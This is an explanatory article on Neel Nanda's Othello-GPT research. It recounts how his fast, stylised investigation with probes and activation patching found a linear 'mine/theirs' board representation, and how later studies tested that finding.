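# Neel Nanda's reflections on the research process behind his Othello-GPT work

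## What was the Othello-GPT puzzle, and why did Nanda publish his research process?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to find out whether a network that learns only from sequences comes to represent the process that produced them. In March 2023 Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the algorithms that networks learn in training), published three linked posts about it. In about 20 hours of research, he had found that the network stores the state of the board in a simpler form than Li's group had concluded. In the third, "Othello-GPT: Reflections on the Research Process", he recounts those hours, including the dead ends, and gives advice on doing such research quickly.

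### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. On each turn, a player must place a disc so that one or more opposing discs are trapped in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs, in every direction, flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The player with more discs at the end wins.

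One move can change distant squares because a line can cross the whole board. Suppose black has a disc on A1 and white has discs on B1 through G1. If black plays H1, all six white discs turn black, including the one on B1, six squares away. Away from the edges, a single disc can change colour many times in one game. Its colour therefore depends on everything that has happened since a player placed it, and working it out from a list of moves takes real computation. It is much easier to work out whether a square is occupied. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied exactly when it appears in the list.

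Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li's plain-language account in The Gradient, gives the example "E3, D3, C4". Each of the 60 playable squares is an arbitrary symbol to the network. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, that there are two colours, or that discs flip. Li and his co-authors trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nanda worked on the second, which had to learn only which moves are legal, since random games contain no strategy.

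That version learned the rules very well. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization alone cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network on data without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Some vocabulary is needed for what goes on inside. For each move in the list the network keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Eight layers (Nanda numbers them 0 to 7) read from this vector in turn and add to it. Each layer begins with eight attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves to the current one. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately; its individual units are the MLP neurons, about 2,000 to a layer. If x is the vector entering a layer, the arithmetic is:

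- x_mid = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs
- x_next = x_mid + the MLP's output

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into 60 logits, one score for each square, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

This design rules out the method a person would use, which is to keep a board and update it after each move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a transformer would need 60 layers to work that way, one for each move in the longest game. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must work out the position another way.

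### Reading a board out of the network

To find out whether the network computes the state of the board, Li's group used probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, softmax(Wx), computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one for each answer, and predicts the answer with the largest sum. The non-linear probe, softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), adds a ReLU step in the middle, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe combine quantities conditionally, as in "this, but only if that", which a weighted sum can't do.

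The two kinds of probe gave very different results. The table shows the lowest error rate that Li and colleagues found for each at any layer. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe recovered the board only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one, but a non-linear probe recovered nearly the whole board. Li and his co-authors concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

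Probe results are easy to misread, however, especially when the probe is powerful. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda gave the extreme example of using GPT-3 as a probe on a very weak language model. The combination would tell nouns from verbs well, but only because GPT-3 can do so unaided. The equivalent for Othello would be a probe that extracts the list of moves from the activations and replays the game itself. The untrained network is a control against this. Its activations still contain some information about the moves, but the non-linear probe recovered the board from them hardly better than the linear one did. The control doesn't rule out a less extreme possibility, in which the trained network does most of the computation but stores something simpler than "black" or "white", and the probe performs the last step.

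There is another gap as well. A probe shows that information is present, and a network can carry information that it never uses. Li's group therefore intervened, changing the activations while the network ran to see whether its moves changed to match. They would pick a disc, say a white one on E6, and decide to make it black. They then used gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts a network's weights, to adjust the activations until the probe reported the altered board B′:

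x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. One edit was not enough, because later layers still use unedited information from earlier in the computation, so the group repeated the procedure at each following layer to the end of the network.

The edits worked. Li and colleagues compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 test positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have seen anything like those boards in training. Nanda took the experiment as very strong evidence that the probe had found something real and that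 the network used it.

### Why the result bothered Nanda

Nanda doubted the form of the representation. His best guess about neural networks in general was the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each feature it computes as a direction in the space of its activations. He explained the idea to The Inside View with the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A network reading it might compute that the text is in English and that it mentions a European landmark. Each of those facts would have its own direction, and the activation vector's coordinate along that direction would be high when the fact holds and near zero when it does not. Nanda and colleagues trace the hypothesis to 2013 work on word vectors by Tomáš Mikolov and co-authors.

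The main argument for the idea that networks store features as directions comes from how they are built. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can immediately use a feature stored as a direction. Interpretability researchers also have a practical reason to hope that the idea is true. The residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it, so any weighted sum of the stream splits into one contribution from each component, and a researcher can trace where a feature came from. A non-linear code cannot be split this way. Nanda wrote that he would have become notably more pessimistic about interpretability if Othello-GPT had used one.

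On this view, if the network stored "E6 is black" as a direction, a linear probe should have found it. The linear probe failed, which left two explanations. Either the network used a non-linear code, or it stored simpler features linearly and the non-linear probe computed the colours from them. Nanda leaned towards the second, but he saw the interventions' success as moderate evidence for the first, because editing the board through the non-linear probe changed the network's play to match the edit. He also distrusted the use of gradient descent to make these edits, because it can push activations far from anything the network would normally produce. He thought that someone who really understood a network's internals should be able to steer it by much cruder means.

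Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a founder of the field with whom he had worked, had discussed the same question with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, and that the two had disagreed. As Nanda understood it, Olah had registered a prediction that the probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network's representation was truly non-linear. Nanda's account is second-hand, but it suggests that the answer was not obvious beforehand. Olah's prediction was correct, as the network linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Wattenberg became a co-author of the paper that followed.

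Results from one board game could not settle the linear representation hypothesis for networks in general, and later research has cast doubt on its broadest form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and adds that finding one linear feature is no evidence that the next will be linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an even stricter version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. Nanda's result therefore supports only the weak version and the practice of looking for a better-chosen linear feature before settling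 for a non-linear one.

### The post and its warning

Nanda's posts appeared in March 2023. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, dates the linear result to the same month. The first post presents the findings, the second sets out open questions, and the third describes the research process. Nanda describes the project as a personal experiment in "speed-running" research and says he got the core results in about two and a half days, or 20 hours. Li had already released the network's weights, data and code, which helped. Nanda estimates that the writing took another month of spare time. He was confident of the main results but expected to find errors in the finer details.

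Nanda published the third post because he wished that more work showed the actual research process and not only the final product. A finished paper normally leaves out the experiments that produced nothing useful and the guesses made on thin evidence, which are what a newcomer would most need to see. He therefore deliberately left the text moderately unpolished, showed intermediate plots that had confused him, and pointed readers to the file of code he had written as he worked. The post is still a reconstruction. Nanda says he turned his research notes into prose, and he calls the narrative "somewhat stylised", so it is better evidence for what he tried, and roughly in what order, than for exactly what he was thinking at each step.

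Nanda opens his advice by warning that he has no idea whether following his suggestions about speed is a good plan, particularly for people new to the field. He writes that working fast and loosely is much easier with experience, because experienced researchers have a sense of which details matter. He adds that anyone who skimps on rigour should go back and check afterwards.

He had a good deal of that experience. According to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), released that February, he had graduated from Cambridge, held several research internships, worked with Olah at Anthropic on the inner circuits of transformers, and then moved to independent research. He had also written TransformerLens, the software library he used for the Othello experiments. He knew nothing about the game when he began.

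In the same warning, Nanda cautioned readers against generalising from one example and said that in hindsight he had been fairly lucky in how fruitful the project was. In the comments under the first post, he added that he had since tried similar bursts of fast research "with much less success", which he attributed partly to not properly clearing time for them.

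## How did he get from no plan to a linear board representation in about 20 hours?

Nanda began with a puzzle and no hypothesis about how to solve it. His one concrete idea was to work out what a non-linear probe trained by Li's group was computing, which looked tedious. So once he had learned the rules, loaded the games and written some plotting code, he tried whatever experiments seemed interesting, to get to know the network. He calls this "gaining surface area" on a problem. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023), which joins the three posts into one page, records what he tried and how he interpreted the results.

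### Starting from the output

The output is the easiest part of the network to interpret, since each logit belongs to a known square. Nanda therefore looked first at which layers raised the logits of legal moves, using a technique called direct logit attribution. It works because the residual stream is a running sum and, as he explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, his reference guide to the field, the last step from that stream to the logits is linear. Leaving aside a normalising step that rescales the stream, the logit of a square s therefore splits into one term for each component:

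logit(s) = w_s · (o₁ + o₂ + …) = w_s · o₁ + w_s · o₂ + …

Here w_s holds the output weights for the square, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the vectors that the components added. Each term is one component's direct effect on the logit. The terms don't include indirect effects, so an early component that matters only because a later neuron uses its output can have a term close to zero.

Nanda ran the model on an arbitrary game and checked a few of its moves. The MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads of layer 7 contributed most to the logits. The MLP of layer 7 had seemed the obvious place to start because only the logits come after it, but it mattered less. A more systematic check was awkward, since an Othello position usually has several legal moves and the number varies. Comparing average contributions to legal and illegal moves gives little weight to the close calls, because most illegal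 moves are obviously illegal, and comparing the extremes can show a difference that is only random noise. Nanda tried both, and the results supported his first impression.

He then plotted the attention patterns, which show how much each head draws on each earlier move, and learned almost nothing from them. He did notice that some heads attended only to every second move, counting back from the current one. Because the players alternate, those heads were attending to a single player's moves. Nanda and colleagues later described heads that attend only to "my" moves and others that attend only to "your" moves, and took them as further evidence that the network tracks ownership rather than colour. Nanda did not understand the pattern when he first saw it, but he now calls it his first hint.

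### One changed move

Many of the network's circuits are active on any one input, which makes it hard to isolate a single computation. Activation patching deals with this by comparing two inputs that differ in one detail. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and stores its activations, runs it on a "corrupted" input, then runs the corrupted input again with one component's activation replaced by its stored clean value. If the output moves back towards the clean result, that component carries some of the difference between the inputs.

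Nanda wanted two games with similar boards whose moves differed in a few key places, so that he could trace how the network computes the board. He couldn't find a principled way to build such a pair, because changing one move tends to change the whole game after it, so he gave up and changed only the last move. This is his first example of being decisive, which he considers by far the most important change in how he worked. When he noticed he was stuck looking for the best method, he used a cruder one.

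He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed the last one from H0 to G0. (His labels use letters for rows and count columns from zero, so C0 is the third square down the left edge.) After H0, C0 is a legal next move. After G0, it isn't. The C0 logit is therefore high in the clean run and low in the corrupted one, and he could measure the effect of any patch on a simple scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

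A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the C0 logit, and 0 means it changed nothing. If the logit were 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 in the patched run, recovery would be 6/8, or 75%.

He was now studying a very small question, how the network uses the fact that the last move was G0 and not H0 to compute that C0 is illegal. Nanda thinks newcomers to interpretability are too reluctant to take on questions this small, and too quick to assume that a result is interesting only if it scales. There is also a technical reason to keep the question narrow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends small changes to the input when exploring, because patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. In a sentence about who leads which country, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will reveal components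 that handle the person, but not those that register that the answer is a country. Comparing G0 with H0 likewise leaves out everything the two positions have in common, which makes the search manageable but limits the result to one pair of positions.

Another advantage of the crude choice was that both inputs were legal games. Some researchers instead corrupt an input with random noise. When Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word, on factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high. They suspect this is partly because noise breaks the network's normal mechanisms.

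### From layers to one neuron

Nanda patched each layer's output in turn. The MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, the attention heads of layer 7 and the MLP of layer 4 mattered a little, and he could ignore the rest.

To narrow things down, he went back to attention, which he expected to be much easier to understand than MLPs. He compared each head's attention pattern in the clean and corrupted runs and saw nothing interesting, though in hindsight the plots contain alternating bands. Then he measured how much each neuron's direct contribution to the C0 logit changed between the runs. Most of the roughly 16,000 neurons were irrelevant, which left about ten to understand. Two in layer 7 had large effects, +2.43 and −2.47, that almost cancelled out.

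He concluded from this that MLP neurons were easier to interpret than attention, the reverse of what he had expected. He explained that he could relate a neuron to the board and its legal moves, but he didn't know how to think about a list of past moves, so he couldn't tell why a head would attend to some and not others. Many of the neurons also seemed to have a single meaning, whereas neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. His conclusion is therefore specific to this case. The attention heads showed the same alternation that eventually gave him the answer, and someone who had already thought of ownership might have recognised it there first.

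After looking through neurons in general for a while, Nanda returned to patching. When he patched individual heads, only one, in layer 7, had much effect, and he could not work out why. Patching every neuron would have been too slow, so he patched only those whose activations differed most between the two runs.

When he patched any single neuron's corrupted activation into the clean run, the C0 logit barely fell. When he instead patched clean activations into the corrupted run, several neurons had large effects, and one of them, L5N1393 (neuron 1393 of layer 5), restored 75% of the logit on its own.

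These results are compatible because the two directions test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from corrupted to clean tests whether a component is necessary, and patching from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough for the network to predict that C0 is legal. Corrupting one does nothing because the other still works, but if both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the output back. Such redundancy did not surprise Nanda, because Li's group had trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours backups.

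The 75% effect also depends on computation outside this one neuron. L5N1393's clean activation reflects what layers 0 to 4 computed from the clean input, so copying it into the corrupted run brings in the result of that computation. The effect was much larger than the neuron's direct contribution to the logit, which indicates that later layers were using its output too.

### What made L5N1393 fire

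The result was so striking that Nanda dropped everything else to try to explain it. He first compared the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The layer 7 MLP had become important in the patched run because one of its neurons, which strongly lowered the C0 logit in the other two runs, was less active. He guessed that the network had learned this to compensate for dropout, decided that it wasn't very interesting, and moved on without testing the guess. He then applied direct logit attribution to L5N1393 and found that it strongly boosted C0 and slightly boosted D1, the next square diagonally down and to the right.

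A standard next step is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they share. Nanda's impulse was to run the network on tens of thousands of games, but he settled for 50 games, or 3,000 moves, and examined the 30 moves (the top 1%) with the highest activations. He gives this as an example of a quick hack that worked fine. It worked because the pattern was almost perfectly regular; a rarer or noisier one could easily have been missed in so small a sample.

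He looked at a few of the 30 positions by hand and then averaged the boards in three ways:

- whether each square was occupied
- the colour of each disc, with black as 1, white as −1 and empty as 0
- the same numbers with the sign reversed on every other move, so that 1 and −1 stood for the two players relative to whose turn it was

Averaging by colour hides the pattern. Some of the positions had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse, so the values cancel and the squares can look empty. With the signs reversed on alternate moves, the average was 1 on D1 and −1 on E2. So whenever the neuron was most active, D1 held a disc belonging to the player who had just moved, and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move.

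Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he thought of reversing the signs, but he believes two observations led him to it. A plot showed that the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He had also noticed the swapped colours on D1 and E2 among the top examples. Even then, he spent some time wondering how best to do the averaging before he realised he could write a simple loop to generate alternating 1s and −1s and multiply the boards by them.

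The pattern makes sense in Othello because if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, I can play C0 and capture D1. It may also explain why this neuron stood out in the patching experiment. G0 is on a diagonal with F1 and E2, so a move there can flip E2, while H0 shares no row, column or diagonal with E2. Changing the last move to G0 probably turned E2 from mine to theirs and removed the capture that had made C0 legal.

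### Why a linear probe could not read colour

Nanda checked the ten most active neurons in each layer and found a few others that made sense in terms of the two players but not in terms of black and white. He had just decided to study another neuron in depth when he wrote in his notes: "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". If the network stores whose disc is on a square, a probe for colour also has to take account of whose turn it is. There are four cases:

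| Player to move | What the network stores | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

"Mine" means black half the time and white the other half, so ownership alone can't tell you a disc's colour. Adding the player to move as a second input doesn't let a linear probe recover colour either. Let m be 1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A linear probe computes a score a·m + b·p + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white cases give −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c. So c would have to be both positive and negative, and no choice of weights works.

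The correct rule is colour = m × p, a pattern known as XOR, or "exclusive or". A non-linear probe can compute XOR, and Nanda suspected that Li's probe had done so by extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combining them.

This explanation also roughly fits the size of Li's error rates. The board holds 5 discs after the first move and 63 after the 59th, an average of 34, so discs fill about 53% of the squares on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on about half the discs, or roughly 26.5% of all squares. Li's best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, which is only somewhat better. When Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes on all moves together, the best probe for colour was 75.0% accurate and the best for ownership was 99.6% accurate.

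### Training the probe first

Nanda did not have those figures yet, only one neuron that fitted the idea well and a handful of others that seemed to fit. His instinct was to examine many more neurons before going on. But he wanted to pursue "big if true" hypotheses, and he was late for work, so he went straight to training a linear probe.

The table shows how to do this without any new labels. On moves where black plays next, "mine" always means black and "theirs" always means white, so an ordinary colour probe will work. Nanda therefore trained one probe on those moves and another on the moves where white plays next. He later acknowledged that relabelling every disc as "mine" or "theirs" and training a single probe would have been cleaner, but it had seemed like more trouble to code.

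He had never trained a probe before, and he guessed most of the details. He read the residual stream after layer 6 because that felt safely late. He chose the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the probe's weights), its learning rate and a batch size of 100 without comparing alternatives. He tracked progress by watching the overall loss, a measure of the probe's error, and the loss on one arbitrary square. He skipped the changes that would have made training faster. The code worked on the first long run, and the training curves clearly showed that the probes were learning the board.

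Skipping the validation was less risky than it sounds, because the probe itself tested the hypothesis more directly than looking at more neurons would have. If the network had stored the board only in a non-linear form, splitting the moves by player should not have made a linear probe work. The shortcuts would have caused more trouble if the probe had failed, because Nanda couldn't have told whether the idea was wrong or he had picked a bad layer or bad settings.

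Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on the moves it was trained for. To compare the two, Nanda subtracted each probe's white direction from its black direction for every square. The resulting directions were nearly opposite, as they should be if black means "mine" on one set of moves and "theirs" on the other. If the network stored colour, they should have been roughly the same. Each probe also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he reversed its output, although it was less accurate in the corners.

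It remained to show that the network used this direction. Nanda couldn't think of a principled way to test that across many games, so he tried the simplest edit he could on a single move. He took the residual stream x after layer 4 and the direction d for one square, scaled to length 1, and reversed the sign of the stream's coordinate along d:

x′ = x − 2(x · d)d

This leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. If d encodes ownership, the edit should turn one disc from mine to theirs, or the reverse. Li's group had needed repeated gradient descent at one layer after another to do the same. Nanda made one edit at a single layer, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the altered board. He tried a few more cases but ran no systematic benchmark, and he considered the interventions the weakest part of his investigation.

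## Did the quickly found result hold up?

Nanda's result contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. After the weekend, he had strong evidence for the first, that a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations. He had a few examples suggesting the second, that the network uses this representation to predict moves. For the most ambitious claim, that the representation explains how the network plays, he had only fragments of an explanation.

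Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turn similar distinctions into definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. In their terms, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal state to the state of the world. The network uses that model if the model is enough to determine the network's output. They also require that the same kind of function fail on the raw input, because otherwise the probe's success reflects the data and not anything the network has learned.

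### What the shortcuts cost

Nanda named most of the weaknesses himself in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The most serious concerned the interventions, which he had tried on only a few positions. Reversing the sign of the coordinate worked well at first, but later cases needed a multiplier s, which he called the scale:

x′ = x − (1 + s)(x · d)d

With s = 1 this is the original edit, and with s = 0 it deletes the coordinate. Nanda tried values up to 16. Trying many values weakens the evidence, because one may work by chance. He suspected that the problem was multiplying the existing coordinate, and that setting it to a fixed size would work better.

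The first time an edit after layer 4 failed, Nanda got good results by editing after layer 3 instead. Flipping two discs at once, F5 and F6, had a weaker and more fragile effect. If the representation is linear, the effects of separate edits should add together. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) assume this for their own interventions in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

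The successful edits were incomplete too. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. In his example, an edit raises a newly legal move from −11 to −4, which makes it about 1,100 times more likely, but still only about a seventh as likely as a move that was legal all along.

Nanda had trained the probe after layer 6. The network turned out to have computed the full board by layer 4, and the probe still worked well there. He had also left out the first and last five moves of each game, partly because the residual stream at the first move is about 20 times as large as at any other, and had dropped games in which a player passes. He believed that Li's group had used whole games, which would make his task somewhat easier than theirs. The omitted cases can be harder for the network itself. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested it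 on 1,000 random games. Its chosen move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of those that followed a pass. The list of moves does not mark passes.

Studying a late layer led Nanda to a subtler error. He had drafted a plot in which many layer 4 neurons each seemed to compute whether one particular square was blank. He was excited until he realised that this made little sense, because a single attention layer can probably determine from the list of moves whether a square is blank, so the network should not need layer 4 neurons to do this.

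Nanda's explanation was that the "blank" direction partly tracked the output weights for the logits. Only a blank square can be a legal move. After layer 6, the residual stream already contains much of the network's prediction, so a probe trained there can use a square's high logit as a sign that it is blank. When Nanda compared the neurons with the output weights, they matched even better, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). He also left open the possibility that the two directions overlap because the network uses blankness to raise the logit.

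Nanda was right to doubt the plot. He and colleagues later found that a linear probe could distinguish blank from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the attention heads of layer 0 and 98.9% just after them. The probe's accuracy could not have revealed the error, because a direction can classify squares almost perfectly and still mix two correlated properties.

L5N1393, the neuron that had led Nanda to the mine/theirs idea, also turned out to be more complicated than it had looked. His explanation was that it fires when C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. To test this, he plotted histograms of its activation for positions with and without this pattern, which should have separated fairly cleanly if the explanation were complete. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but the neuron was also negative in many of those positions, so the pattern is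 necessary but not sufficient for strong activation.

Nanda could not have seen this from the 30 strongest activations, because that sample contains no positions where the pattern is present but the neuron doesn't activate. Another warning sign was that the neuron slightly raises the logit for D1, which can't be a legal move if a disc is already there. Nanda suspected that his account was missing a condition and invited others to finish the analysis.

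### Is the board linearly readable?

The systematic test came in September 2023. According to Nanda and colleagues, Nanda led an early version of the experiments, and Andrew Lee ran all of those in the published paper. They trained one probe for each layer on whole sets of moves, with every disc labelled as mine or yours, and tested each one on 1,000 games it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 90.9% after layer 0 to 99.0% after layer 4 and peaked at 99.6% after layer 6. Probes for disc colour reached at most 75.0%.

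That paper used the same network as the weekend project. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got almost the same result. Accuracy was 99.5% with squares labelled "mine" or "yours" and about 75% with squares labelled by colour. The finding therefore does not depend on one particular set of weights.

The result does not depend on the exact rules of Othello either. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of the game. In one, only the outermost two trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. In every variant, linear probes recovered whether each square was mine, yours or empty. They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the symbols for the squares scrambled. The probe directions for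 the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave only 0.68.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't reveal how a network arranges information as a whole. They instead trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and looked for linear maps between their final-layer activations. The models' representations were very similar, and the researchers report up to 99% accuracy in matching positions even without paired examples. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The study extends the work to other architectures, but similarity between models does not show that they use the mine/theirs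 encoding or that any of them uses a board to choose moves.

A further objection is that a high score means little if the answer is easy to predict from the list of moves. Garg measured how easy it is. He gave classifiers simple facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how many moves ago, but never simulated a flip. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The accuracy of the best classifier is the floor. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board, and a probe's score becomes the share of the gap that it closes:

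share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear colour probe did worse than a baseline that only records who placed each disc, so its 74% is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe closed nearly all of the gap above that baseline, which is the strongest support so far for Nanda's choice of encoding. Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers had used, so these scores probably understate what the activations contain. But a baseline that roughly approximated flips would score higher, and each probe would then close a smaller share of the gap. The weekend's central finding has held up under better training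 and controls, and the basic idea has not changed.

### Does the network use it?

None of those scores show that the network relies on the board. For that, Nanda and colleagues repeated the 1,000-position benchmark from Li's group. They pushed the residual stream towards "mine", "yours" or "empty" by adding the probe's direction p for the square, multiplied by a constant α:

x′ = x + αp

They counted errors as Li's group had, and the table includes that group's gradient-descent method for comparison.

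| Average errors per position | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This supplied the evidence that Nanda's handful of examples could not. It also qualified the most striking part of the weekend's result, that one edit at one layer seemed to be enough. In the benchmark, the researchers made the edit at every layer, and the network changed its predictions reliably only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that this may be due to the same leftover information that had made Li's group repeat its edits, or that the network may partly repair its computation after an edit. Baldwin also reports near-perfect edits with simple probe directions, and Chawla and colleagues found that adding directions at all eight layers worked on their variants.

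Hazineh and colleagues did edit one layer at a time, using another method. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and replaced the activations with an estimate of what they would have been after the other. They then checked whether the network's logits came to resemble those for the other move. On average over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was close to its most accurate there, so the network seems to no longer use the board state by that point.

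Their smaller networks show even more clearly that probe accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a network uses its board representation. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from its activations. But changing that representation in their one-layer networks did not steer the next move. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

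### Does it explain how the network plays?

If the network always computed the full board before deriving the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probe classified all 64 squares correctly. They compared it with the earliest layer at which the network's output weights, applied directly to the residual stream, ranked the legal moves highest. From about move 30 of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each legal move possible.

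One possible reason is that as the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves. The network might then use a simpler clue, such as whether a square is empty and next to certain discs. But it still used the board. When the researchers edited positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They therefore suggested that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board later.

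Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect late in the game and suggested that the network might then rely only on "surface statistics". The two results are hard to compare because the groups used different networks, edits and measures. Still, the successful late-game edits are evidence against the idea that Li's network stops using its representation of the board altogether.

How the network computes the board is a separate puzzle. Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents, as directions, which discs the latest move flipped, and that subtracting this direction for a flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Knowing the flips would be enough to update the board after each move, but the network's eight layers are too few to compute the board that way.

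In 2024 Jennifer Lin and co-authors proposed that the network had instead learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one such rule in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is only a rule of thumb, since the neuron doesn't check who owns the discs. Lin's group offered the idea as a best guess and could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

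Singh's group automated the search for such neurons. To predict each neuron's activation, they fitted a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. As an example of a rule to look up, they used the one Nanda had proposed for L5N1393. The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high when they replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees, but dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

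Singh and colleagues then switched off neurons tied to one particular way of making a move legal. For moves outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect was about ten times as common where the rule predicted it, but it was still absent in most of those positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which do not fit the idea of separate local rules. Nanda's representation gave researchers start and end points for tracing these computations, but they do not yet have a complete account of them.

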